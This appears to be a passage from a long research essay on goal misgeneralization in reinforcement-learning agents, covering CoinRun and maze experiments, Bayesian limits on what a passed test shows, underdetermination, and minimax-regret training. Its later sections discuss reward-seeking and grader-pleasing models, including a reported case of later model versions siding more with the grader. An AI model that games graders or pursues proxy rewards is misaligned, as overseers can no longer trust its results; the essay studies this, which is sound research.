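| ACE, with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |
| ACE, without feedback | 65.42% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Blind policy | 55.50% |

The version without feedback pursued the average of the two hypotheses, which is sensible when an agent can achieve both goals in the same level. The human answer added another 6.3 points. The extra training probably didn't just make the agent better at running and jumping, because 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the ordinary agent's 200 million. The ACE agent also went back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent jumped against the end wall forever.

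These results are hard to check because ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm arrives at its two hypotheses. Two of the authors, including Armstrong, were at the company Aligned AI. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the paper doesn't break these misses down into deaths, wrong turns and ignored coins.

DivDis and ACE also have a different purpose from a decorrelating test. The test is meant to show which goal an agent has learned, whereas ACE has a person identify the goal the designers intended, then trains the agent on the answer. The same levels are useful for both purposes because the hypotheses disagree on them.

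One bit was enough because ACE had reduced the possibilities to two, and the intended goal was one of them. But the coin's colour, its shape and the fact that it ended the episode still occurred together, so the person's choice between a coin and the end of a level could not show which of the three the reward depended on.

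## Why does a pass leave untested proxies standing?

A pass counts only against proxies that would have made the agent fail. Suppose an agent collects the coin wherever the tester puts it. It isn't just running to the end of the level. But an agent that goes to any yellow object would collect the same coins, so the pass gives us no evidence about whether this agent is pursuing coins or yellow objects.

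The argument has two premises:

1. A test result lowers the odds of one hypothesis against another only if the first hypothesis made that result less likely than the second did.
2. If a proxy is confounded with the intended goal in a test, an agent pursuing either one is equally likely to pass.

It follows that a pass leaves the odds between the intended goal and a confounded proxy exactly where they were.

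The first premise is a rule of probability. The second is true by definition if the confounding is exact, but real levels can separate cues by accident. One CoinRun network responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin, and similar scenery might occasionally draw an agent that seeks yellow objects away from the real coin. Many ordinary relocations could then provide a little evidence about yellow objects, though the tester would have to look for it.

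A clear fail tells the tester more than a pass about whether the agent has the intended goal. If a competent agent runs past a coin it could easily have collected, this is evidence against both the coin and yellow objects in general as its goal. The tester may not know what the agent is pursuing, but the agent isn't pursuing what the designers wanted.

### The ceiling on a pass

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. The tester multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of a pass under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are four hypotheses and no noise:

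| What the agent pursues | Probability before | Chance of a pass | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The end of the level | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The wall | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any yellow object | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |

For the coin, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.4\times 1}{0.4\times 1+0.3\times 0+0.1\times 0+0.2\times 1}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.67.$$

The pass makes the coin more probable, but it also raises the probability of the yellow proxy from 0.2 to 0.33. The coin is twice as likely as the proxy both before and after the test.

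Moving the coin again changes nothing, because both remaining hypotheses predict another pass. With noisy results, the probability that the agent wants the coin rises gradually towards the same limit of two thirds. If, as in the earlier example, agents seeking coins or yellow objects get the coin in 95% of levels and agents ignoring it get it in 55.5%, that probability is 0.48 after the agent gets one coin, 0.64 after five in a row and 0.66 after ten.

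In general, if the intended goal has prior probability $p$ and the proxies confounded with it have a total prior probability of $q$, passes alone can't raise the probability of the intended goal above

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Only a test that separates coins from other yellow objects can get past this ceiling. For example, the tester could put a yellow gem on a side platform in a level with no coin. Suppose a yellow-seeker would fetch the gem 95% of the time and a coin-seeker would pick it up by accident 5% of the time. If the agent leaves the gem alone once, the odds in favour of the coin rise from 2:1 to 38:1, a probability of 0.97, which no number of further relocations could achieve.

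The priors in this example are invented, so the figure of 0.67 means little in itself. Langosco and colleagues include the same kind of calculation in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, weighting each possible goal by its prior and by how well it explains the agent's path, but they concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. Whatever the priors are, there is a limit to how much confidence a pass can justify, unless the tester gives the confounded proxies zero weight.

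### What the test would have caught

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges tests without using priors. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), she says that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false, or flawed in a specific way, if it were. She calls this probability the severity of the test. She applies the same standard to particular errors in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004), where she says that failing to find an error is a good sign that it is absent only if the test would very probably have found it had it been present.

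Suppose the tester relocates the coin in ten levels and counts nine or ten coins as a pass. At the rates above, an agent that ignores coins would pass only 2.5% of the time, but a yellow-seeker would pass 91% of the time. The yellow-seeker would fail the other 9% of the time only because it was clumsy, and an equally clumsy coin-seeker would fail just as often.

The same ten levels are therefore a severe test of the claim that the agent doesn't ignore coins, but they don't test the claim that it prefers coins to other yellow things. A tester who reports that the agent "passed" should say which of these claims the result supports.

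Mayo describes a fallacy that leads people from the first claim to the second. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it is infinitely better evidence for the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. But it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% or 60% are white. Similarly, a noise-free pass is infinitely better evidence for the coin than for the end of the level, and someone who compared only those two would report overwhelming support for the coin.

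Mayo criticizes the practice of testing one hypothesis against a single rival, and doesn't accuse all Bayesian inference of the fallacy. The four-way calculation avoids it for the proxies on its list. Her approach and the Bayesian one can still differ on whether it matters how the tester got the result. Suppose a developer keeps inventing decorrelating tests until the agent passes one, then publishes only that one. Under each hypothesis, the chance of passing that test is the same as if the developer had planned it from the start. Mayo would still consider the pass poor evidence, because this search would probably have produced a pass even if the agent had the wrong goal. A careful Bayesian would also want to know about the failed tests.

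### The rats that heard the floor

A story from animal psychology shows how many cues an experimenter can overlook. In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) described a 1937 experiment in which a man named Young ran rats in a long corridor. The rats came in through doors along one side, and the food was behind doors along the other. Young wanted them to learn to go to the third door along from wherever he started them, but they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before.

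The corridor was so uniform that Young couldn't see how the rats recognized the door. He painted all the doors alike, but the rats could still tell them apart. He used chemicals to change the smell after each run, then covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the lights or the laboratory, but they still recognized the door. Finally he found that they were going by the sound of the floor as they ran over it. When he put the corridor in sand, the rats had to learn to use the third door. If he relaxed any of these precautions, they could tell the doors apart again.

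That last detail suggests that any one of the cues was enough for the rats. So they could have been using smell even though they still found the door when Young changed it, because they could have fallen back on another cue. Removing one cue at a time works well if the agent needs all of its cues. If any one is enough, the agent will carry on as before each time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it uses none of them. In that case, it is better to remove all the cues but one and see whether that one is enough.

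Feynman's account is not entirely accurate. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, an essay that tries to trace the experiment, found no researcher named Young who fits the description. The obvious candidate was the animal psychologist Paul Thomas Young, but he had held a doctorate for nearly 20 years by 1937, and none of his publications match the experiment. The essay concludes that the experimenter was probably Quin Curtis, who wrote theses on the subject in 1931 and 1936. His work belonged to a long programme on "floor cues" at the University of Michigan, led by John Shepard, who published very little of it.

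A 1935 textbook by the psychologists Maier and Schneirla reports that when Curtis covered a concrete floor with 1.5 inches of sand, the rats did substantially worse. This supports Feynman's main point, that rats were using the floor in a way that could mislead experimenters. But the maze in the textbook consisted of repeated units with left and right turns, whereas Feynman described a corridor of doors, and his memory may have made the sequence of paint, smell, light and sand neater than it was. Researchers also disagreed about whether rats can learn a maze without any such cues. A 1948 review listed several experiments in which rats couldn't and several in which they apparently managed by the feel of their own movements.

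In Feynman's version, Young kept looking because the rats kept doing the wrong thing, and he could tell from each failure that he had missed a cue. A tester whose agent passes gets no such warning. If the agent goes to anything yellow and the only yellow things in the test levels are coins, it will behave perfectly, and the tester has no obvious reason to look further.

### Proxies nobody has listed

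A tester who thinks of yellow objects can test for them, but it is harder to know what to do about proxies that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how philosophers of science have long worried about the same problem with theories. John Stuart Mill thought that a hypothesis explaining all the known facts might have a thousand equally possible rivals that our minds are "unfitted to conceive".

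The physicist Pierre Duhem applied this to experiments designed to decide between two theories. Refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles proves that it is a wave only if it can't be anything else, and Duhem asked how anyone could know that. Relocating the coin is an experiment of this kind. Refuting "the end of the level" would prove "the coin" only if there were no other possibilities.

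The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that we should take this worry seriously even if later evidence could always separate the rivals, because whenever we have to decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably another that fits the existing evidence equally well and that nobody has thought of yet. As historical evidence, he pointed out that the observations that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had conceived of at the time.

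Stanford concedes that this evidence is fallible. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that it doesn't show that the theories scientists accept are likely to have plausible rivals of this kind. The analogy with agents is also imperfect. A small game contains far fewer cues than there are possible theories of nature, which makes the tester's job easier. But scientists have often spent decades looking for rivals to an important theory, while a tester may have spent only an afternoon looking for other cues the agent could be using.

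We can account for this uncertainty by reserving some probability for "something else". If the tester reserves 0.1 and scales the other four priors down to total 0.9, the coin starts at 0.36 and yellow objects at 0.18. Nobody can say how likely an unlisted proxy is to pass, so the result is a range. The coin's probability after the relocation is 0.56 if all the unlisted proxies predict a pass and 0.67, as before, if none do.

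If the agent also passes a noise-free test with the yellow gem, the probability that it is pursuing the coin is between 0.78 and 1. The tester can't narrow this range much without identifying some of the unlisted proxies and working out how an agent pursuing them would behave.

### Coins before Tuesday

Some rivals are easy to describe but impossible to test in time. Nelson Goodman constructed the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

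Suppose the developers will release an agent on Tuesday. Its goal could be to get the coin before Tuesday and run to the far wall from then on. Every pass before Tuesday is as consistent with this goal as with the intended one.

Whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on the language we start from, so a date in their definitions is not enough to rule out such goals. Goodman showed this by defining a second word, "bleen", with the colours the other way round. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need to mention the date to define green, which for them would be grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman thought that we rightly prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in many more past predictions.

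Entrenchment may explain why people expect green emeralds, but we can't use it to predict what a network will do with a coin, because a network that learns only from pixels hasn't learned our vocabulary. The maze agents received yellow as two separate signals, so a tester who asked only whether they had learned "yellow" or "line" was using distinctions the agents may not have used.

A CoinRun agent can't respond to the date, because nothing on the screen shows it. A realistic version of the problem needs a cue the agent can detect, such as signs that it is being tested.

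### Which differences a new level could reveal

Some differences between goals don't matter, however many tests they survive. As we have seen, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each makes no difference to an optimal agent. Amin and Singh also prove the converse: two reward functions call for the same behaviour in every environment with the same states only if they differ in this way. To check whether two reward functions are equivalent, we rescale each one so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1:

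$$\frac{R(s)-\min R}{\max R-\min R}.$$

For example, suppose the possible states are being at a coin, at a yellow gem or at a wall:

| Reward for coin, gem, wall | After rescaling |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 25, 5, 5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The first two reward functions are equivalent, so no test can or needs to separate them. An environment that offers a choice between the gem and the wall would distinguish the third from them. In a game that ends, the equivalence requires the added constant to apply after the ending too. Otherwise, an agent that receives 5 extra points for every step of play would avoid the coin to keep the game going.

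On this account, the yellow proxy is an experimental problem, which the right environment can solve. Amin and Singh's results are encouraging for such problems, but their method takes the list of states as given and doesn't search for the missing distinctions that an unlisted cue would add. If the tester's list has a single entry for "at a yellow object", no environment described with that list can separate coins from gems.

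Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the list of distinctions has no natural end. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any piece, only some of its ingredients, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. They conclude that we can measure how well a particular model of goals fits a system, but cannot objectively measure whether the system is directed at a goal.

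A tester could settle many of these questions one at a time, for instance by swapping one piece of cheese for another. But each answer allows a finer question, so no series of behavioural tests can determine how finely to describe the goal. In practice, the description only has to be fine enough to predict what the agent will do in the situations it will meet. If the mouse will only ever meet one kind of cheese, it makes no practical difference whether it wants that kind or cheese in general. However, the tester seldom knows all the situations an agent will meet. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

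They also doubt that looking inside the network would solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. Neither kind did better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the networks were very simple and the classifiers were given only their raw weights. Researchers more often examine a network's activity while it is running.

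### Are the surviving rules too contrived to matter?

Most of the rules that survive a test are absurd. In the earlier count for six cues, $2^{60}$ rules survived a relocation, and nearly all of them were arbitrary lists of exceptions. Many philosophers would ignore such rules until someone makes a case for one. Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, challenges others to "give us a rival explanation", and he would consider that explanation on its merits.

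This objection is a good reason to consider the rules' total probability instead of counting them. Suppose all the contrived rules together start with 1% and each predicts a pass. In the four-way example, with the other priors scaled down slightly, they would end up with about 1.7% after the relocation, whether there were a hundred or $2^{60}$. A tester could reasonably give the goal that changes on Tuesday far less than that.

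A preference for simple rules can favour a proxy over the intended goal. "Any yellow object" is simpler than "the coin", since recognizing a coin requires both its colour and its shape. Suppose we halve a rule's prior for each extra feature it requires. The yellow proxy then starts out twice as likely as the coin. After a pass it is still twice as likely, so the coin's probability is at most one third. Researchers also used simplicity to explain the original CoinRun failure, where running right was easier to learn than finding the coin.

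What counts as simple also depends on the learner. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests sometimes chased the keys drawn in its own inventory display. The maze agents relied on individual colour channels. The essay on Feynman's rats quotes a case from an Oxford laboratory in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by colour differences their eyes should barely have been able to detect, but were in fact smelling the paint. These cues were all easy for the learners to use, and the experimenters don't seem to have had them in mind when they designed the tasks.

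We know about these cases because someone found the behaviour odd enough to investigate, so we can't estimate from them how often learners use unlisted cues. But they do show that we should give unlisted rivals, taken together, much more weight than we would give grue.

### Wouldn't a capable system ask?

Another objection is that this problem affects only weak agents. A system that can do science must be able to notice when its evidence fits two hypotheses equally well. When such a system first saw a coin in the middle of a level, it would realize that the coin and the end of the level had always appeared together in training. It could then ask which of them the designers meant.

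Whether a system has any reason to ask what its designers intended depends on what it already wants. Suppose it gets 10 points for achieving what it wants and loses 1 for asking. A system that wants to do whatever the designers intended, and thinks the coin and the end of the level are equally likely to be the intended goal, can expect 5 points if it guesses and 9 if it asks. A system that wants to reach the end of the level gets 10 points by running there and 9 if it asks first. It may know that the designers meant the coin, but this knowledge gives it no reason to go to the coin.

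Human evolution is a similar case. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people care more about things like food and love. Learning about evolution doesn't usually make people want as many children as possible.

The objection therefore works for systems that already aim to do what their designers intended, but the tester was trying to find out whether training had produced such a system. In the CoinRun experiment with ACE, a person got to choose between the coin and the end of the level because the designers had built that question into the method. If a system asks unprompted, that is some evidence that it cares about the answer, but weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that only wanted approval would also have a reason to ask.

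## What changes when decorrelated levels are added to training?

Developers who find that their agent runs past the coin will probably want to train it on levels like the ones it failed. If the coin is sometimes away from the wall in training, an agent that only runs right misses some of the reward, and the training algorithm can start to correct it. But those levels are then much less useful as a test, because the agent has been trained on them.

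### How fast a rare penalty works

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training spreads or suppresses a trait using the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. A trait is any measurable property of a model's behaviour, such as heading for the corner. Let $s$ be how strongly a particular piece of behaviour shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that behaviour. If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, its average level $T$ changes by

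$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany whatever the update reinforces, even if the trait itself earns nothing.

Suppose that a mouse has only two habits, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese. Each update multiplies the frequency of a habit by its average reward, relative to the overall average. Cheese-seeking always earns 1. Corner-seeking also earns 1 when the cheese is in the corner, but earns nothing in the proportion $\alpha$ of levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Each update then multiplies the odds of corner-seeking by $1-\alpha$. If the mouse starts out using both habits equally, this is how often it heads for the corner after 100 updates:

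| Levels with the cheese elsewhere ($\alpha$) | Corner-seeking after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 47.5% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 10% | Less than 0.01% |

Real networks don't learn this neatly, but the example shows how a proxy can persist through training if the levels that penalize it are rare. The correction also requires the mouse to go for the cheese at least sometimes. As Soubki and colleagues point out, a trait that never appears in a model's behaviour can't become more common, however well it correlates with reward.

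### A few random coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues fixed their shield game in a similar way, by training on longer episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes sometimes had no monsters left, which made shields useless, and it behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. The training episodes could be shorter than the test episodes, provided they included that situation.

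The maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and increased the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

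One possible explanation is that a slightly different proxy still worked in every training level. A mouse that goes to the top right region and then looks for the cheese will find it there, whatever the size of the region. In CoinRun, the few randomly placed coins could be anywhere the agent could reach, so no such region existed. A few widely scattered examples may therefore be more effective than a small variation in every level, although the two games differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish this.

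Even when most levels separate the cues, the agent may learn the proxy first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In a second phase it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, even though about two thirds of its training episodes penalized heading for the corner. It went straight to the cheese only in a third phase. An estimate of the policy's complexity rose from phase to phase as its performance improved, which fits the idea that agents learn simpler proxies first.

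### What a later pass is worth

In all their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues kept the test levels out of training, so the agent's response to a relocated coin showed how it generalized to a situation it hadn't been trained on. Once training includes relocated coins, an agent that collects them is only doing what it was rewarded for.

Suppose an agent collects relocated coins after training on them. It may pursue coins everywhere, or it may have learned an exception, going for the coin in levels that resemble the randomized ones and running right in all others. If the agent had never trained on a relocated coin, the exception would be far-fetched, because nothing in training would have produced it. To use invented numbers, a tester might then think that pursuing coins everywhere was 40 times as likely as the exception. Training on relocated coins rewards the exception directly,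 so the tester might lower this to 3 times as likely. Testing the agent on more relocated levels would leave the odds at 3 to 1, because both kinds of agent pass.

The maze-region result suggests that such exceptions are realistic, because agents learned to find cheese that was slightly out of place but still failed when it was far away.

The added levels also don't penalize proxies that remain confounded with the coin. An agent that goes to any yellow object earns full reward in every relocated level, so training on those levels doesn't discourage this behavior. Adding levels with a yellow gem and no coin would penalize it, but those levels could then no longer serve as a held-out test for this proxy. It therefore makes sense to keep some kinds of separation between the coin and its proxies out of training.

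### When distinguishing levels are too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, both mathematically and experimentally, whether a handful of unusual levels is always enough, as the 2% result might suggest. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than $C$, where scores lie between 0 and 1. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ after deployment, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$.

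Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average score over the training levels but rarely finds the exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume only that training finds some policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training might find a policy that is optimal for the proxy after deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$.

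The argument is short:

1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, is one of those that do badly on the true goal.
2. In non-distinguishing training levels, it loses nothing by the true goal.
3. In distinguishing training levels, it can lose at most 1, because scores lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the allowed $\varepsilon$.
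4. After deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a proportion $\beta$ of levels, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

For example, suppose training gets within 0.02 of the best average score, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and $C$ is 0.7. A policy that ignores the true goal in every distinguishing level loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may produce it. If every level after deployment is distinguishing, the same policy loses more than 0.7.

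The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. Training is also not necessarily safe once $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A policy that loses just over $C$ in every distinguishing level has an average training loss of just over $\alpha C$, so with these numbers the assumption about training excludes it only once $\alpha$ reaches about 2.9%. Policies that fail in only some distinguishing levels can still satisfy that assumption at higher values of $\alpha$.

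Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from one level in 100,000 to one in ten and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. They used the cheese maze, the key-and-chest game, and a second maze in which the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually sat on. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy in the cheese maze and the key game until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, they stopped pursuing it when 1% of training levels were distinguishing.

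The dish may be an easier proxy to correct because it too moves around the maze. A dish-seeking mouse can already find an object anywhere and only has to learn which object to go to, whereas a corner-seeking mouse may also have to learn to search.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the CoinRun result shows that 2% decorrelated levels prevents misgeneralization, which is a little stronger than the original claim of a great improvement. Their own results show that no single percentage applies to all tasks. Training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust in the dish maze, although it would be a remedy in the example with two habits.

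A language-model experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that the share of decorrelated examples needed in training can exceed half. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right half the time or more, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

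A question with a wrong suggestion plays the same role as a distinguishing level, because following the suggestion earns nothing. In the runs where half the suggestions were wrong, about 800 of the 1,600 training questions played this role, a far larger share than the 10% that was enough in the mazes. The likely reason this wasn't enough is that the model wasn't good enough at arithmetic. If it solves fewer than half the questions on its own, it earns more by following suggestions that are right half the time. Decorrelated examples can favour the intended goal only if the agent can earn more by pursuing it than by following the proxy.

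### Minimizing the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to reduce their worst shortfall instead of raising their average score. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best possible score in that level:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In the earlier maze with the cheese four moves away, a mouse that stays in the corner has a regret of 0.729, equal to the best possible score. A mouse that takes six moves to reach the cheese has a regret of 0.139. If walls seal off the cheese, every mouse has zero regret. Regret is therefore more useful than the plain score for choosing levels, because a program that looked for the lowest scores would pick impossible mazes, which the mouse learns nothing from.

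In the proposed training method, a program called the adversary searches for training levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels to reduce it. This objective is called minimax regret because the agent minimizes the maximum regret that the adversary can find.

The second theorem shows that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on this objective also has an average score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under every distribution of levels. The proof relies on the policy being able to see which level it is in. Such a policy could act optimally in each level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels.

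The theorem doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so it covers proxies nobody has thought of, provided pursuing them does badly in at least one available level. Ordinary decorrelating tests don't offer this coverage, because the tester has to decide which cues to separate.

However, the two theorems assume that training has succeeded to very different degrees. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common levels. An agent can fail completely in one of them and still be within 0.001 of the best average score, but to have a worst-case regret of 0.001 it must do almost perfectly in all 1,000. The second theorem assumes that training has achieved this much harder goal, without showing that it can.

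The basic result also assumes a perfect adversary, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. If the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee has to allow for that too.

### How the adversary finds the right levels

The adversary chooses levels using only an estimate of the mouse's regret in each one, so it doesn't need to detect that the mouse is heading for the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret, so the adversary has no reason to keep the level. When the cheese is elsewhere, the regret is high and the adversary uses the level again. Once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them.

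The simpler of the two adversaries that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keeps a store of levels. It sometimes samples new levels from the usual generator and sometimes trains the agent on stored ones. In both cases it estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. Suppose the generator has produced 10,000 levels, of which 1% are distinguishing. A store with room for 100 levels could then hold only distinguishing ones, so every level the agent replayed would be distinguishing, instead of one in a hundred.

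The more advanced adversary, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a useful level. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL still had to find its first distinguishing levels by sampling.

Both adversaries usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above $\alpha$. In the cheese maze, every version prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum score for each level, and was then robust in all three environments at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to one level in 100,000. The simpler adversary depends more on luck, because it can't store a distinguishing level that never turns up.

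The researchers also mapped where individual agents succeeded. They fixed the walls and the starting square, created 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese, and coloured each square by the agent's average score with the cheese there. Many agents reached the cheese in some positions but not others. The successful area grew as $\alpha$ increased or the training method improved.

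A tester who tries only a few positions could easily misjudge an agent like this. An agent that finds the cheese in 80% of positions would pass a test with three randomly chosen positions 51% of the time, and a test with ten positions 11% of the time. The maps come from one trained agent per setting, so they show that such partial success occurs but not how much it varies between training runs.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

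Outside small games, developers rarely know the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate that needs no special knowledge of the task. It subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. This works badly if the agent has never done well in the level.

In the key-and-chest game, distinguishing levels have only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to open many by chance. Suppose the best possible score in such a level is 2.91, but the agent has never opened a chest there. Its highest and average scores are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 2.91. In a level with ten chests, the agent may once have scored about 3 and now average 2, so the estimated regret is 1. The adversary keeps the ten-chest level and discards the three-chest level, although the agent would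 have learned more from the latter.

In the experiments, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The researchers think its greater flexibility hurt it, because the biased estimates misled it more than they misled the simpler adversary. Researchers are working on better estimates, and one possible improvement is to train a second agent to find out how high a score is achievable.

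### What the adversary can't find

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate. If cheese is the only yellow object in every possible maze, a mouse that pursues yellow objects has no regret in any of them, so the adversary cannot find a level that penalizes this proxy. The mouse may still go wrong when it first encounters another yellow object, such as a lemon.

Changing the generator can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even when the original levels were all non-distinguishing, provided that its edits could produce distinguishing ones. Developers no longer have to name the proxy, but they still have to allow edits that can produce a level exposing it. An edit that moves the cheese can separate it from the corner, while separating cheese from other yellow things requires an edit that adds another yellow thing.

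The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases. A mistake there could do more harm under regret-based training than under ordinary training. Suppose a bug gives the mouse 5 points for touching a certain wall in one level out of 10,000. In ordinary training, the mouse would hardly ever see that level. An adversary that selects for high regret would count the missed 5 points as a large shortfall and replay the level until the mouse learned to touch the wall.

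The researchers hope the method will improve as AI systems do, because more capable systems should make better adversaries. That is plausible for finding rare levels within a given set. But a better search doesn't correct a wrong reward, and it can't find a level that the generator can't produce.

### Varied training and general proxies

Adding many kinds of levels to training makes it harder for an agent to rely on a cue that works in only some of them, which favors strategies that work in all of them. Pursuing the intended goal is one such strategy, but a model that can reason about its own training could also succeed on every level by working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

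*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training with the same total compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training episodes evenly among environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets 1,000 episodes of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten episodes if there are 1,000. A strategy that applies in every environment gets 10,000 episodes in both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances.

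An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy model of the process. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on habits specific to that environment. If the first kind makes up a proportion $p$ of attempts and earns $a$ on average, and the second earns $b$, the expected reward is

$$pa+(1-p)b.$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, training increases $p$. But training also improves the local habits. If $b$ catches up with $a$ while reward-seeking is still rare, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking may never spread.

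The number of environments affects this race. In the main example, reasoning about reward transfers well between environments, while local habits hardly transfer. Each new environment therefore speeds up the spread of reward-seeking everywhere without helping the local habits elsewhere. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

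The result depends on reward-seeking starting with an average advantage and transferring at least as well as the local habits. The toy model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up the effects of transfer linearly, and assumes that learning local habits doesn't make reward-seeking more effective. The post warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing the ideas on small language models in which researchers can measure these quantities.

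One commenter pointed out that transferring well doesn't make a skill reward-seeking, since arithmetic probably transfers well too. A habit of doing what the user asked probably does as well. The argument explains why varied training might favour general strategies over local ones, but it doesn't explain why reward-seeking would beat other general strategies. One possible reason is that graders sometimes reward things the designers didn't want, and in those cases a reward-seeker scores higher than a model that does what the designers intended.

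The CoinRun result still holds. A small network whose only input is an image of the game cannot reason about graders, so placing the coin at random can remove one proxy without encouraging one based on the grader. The prediction matters more for language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with the grader than earlier versions from the same training run.

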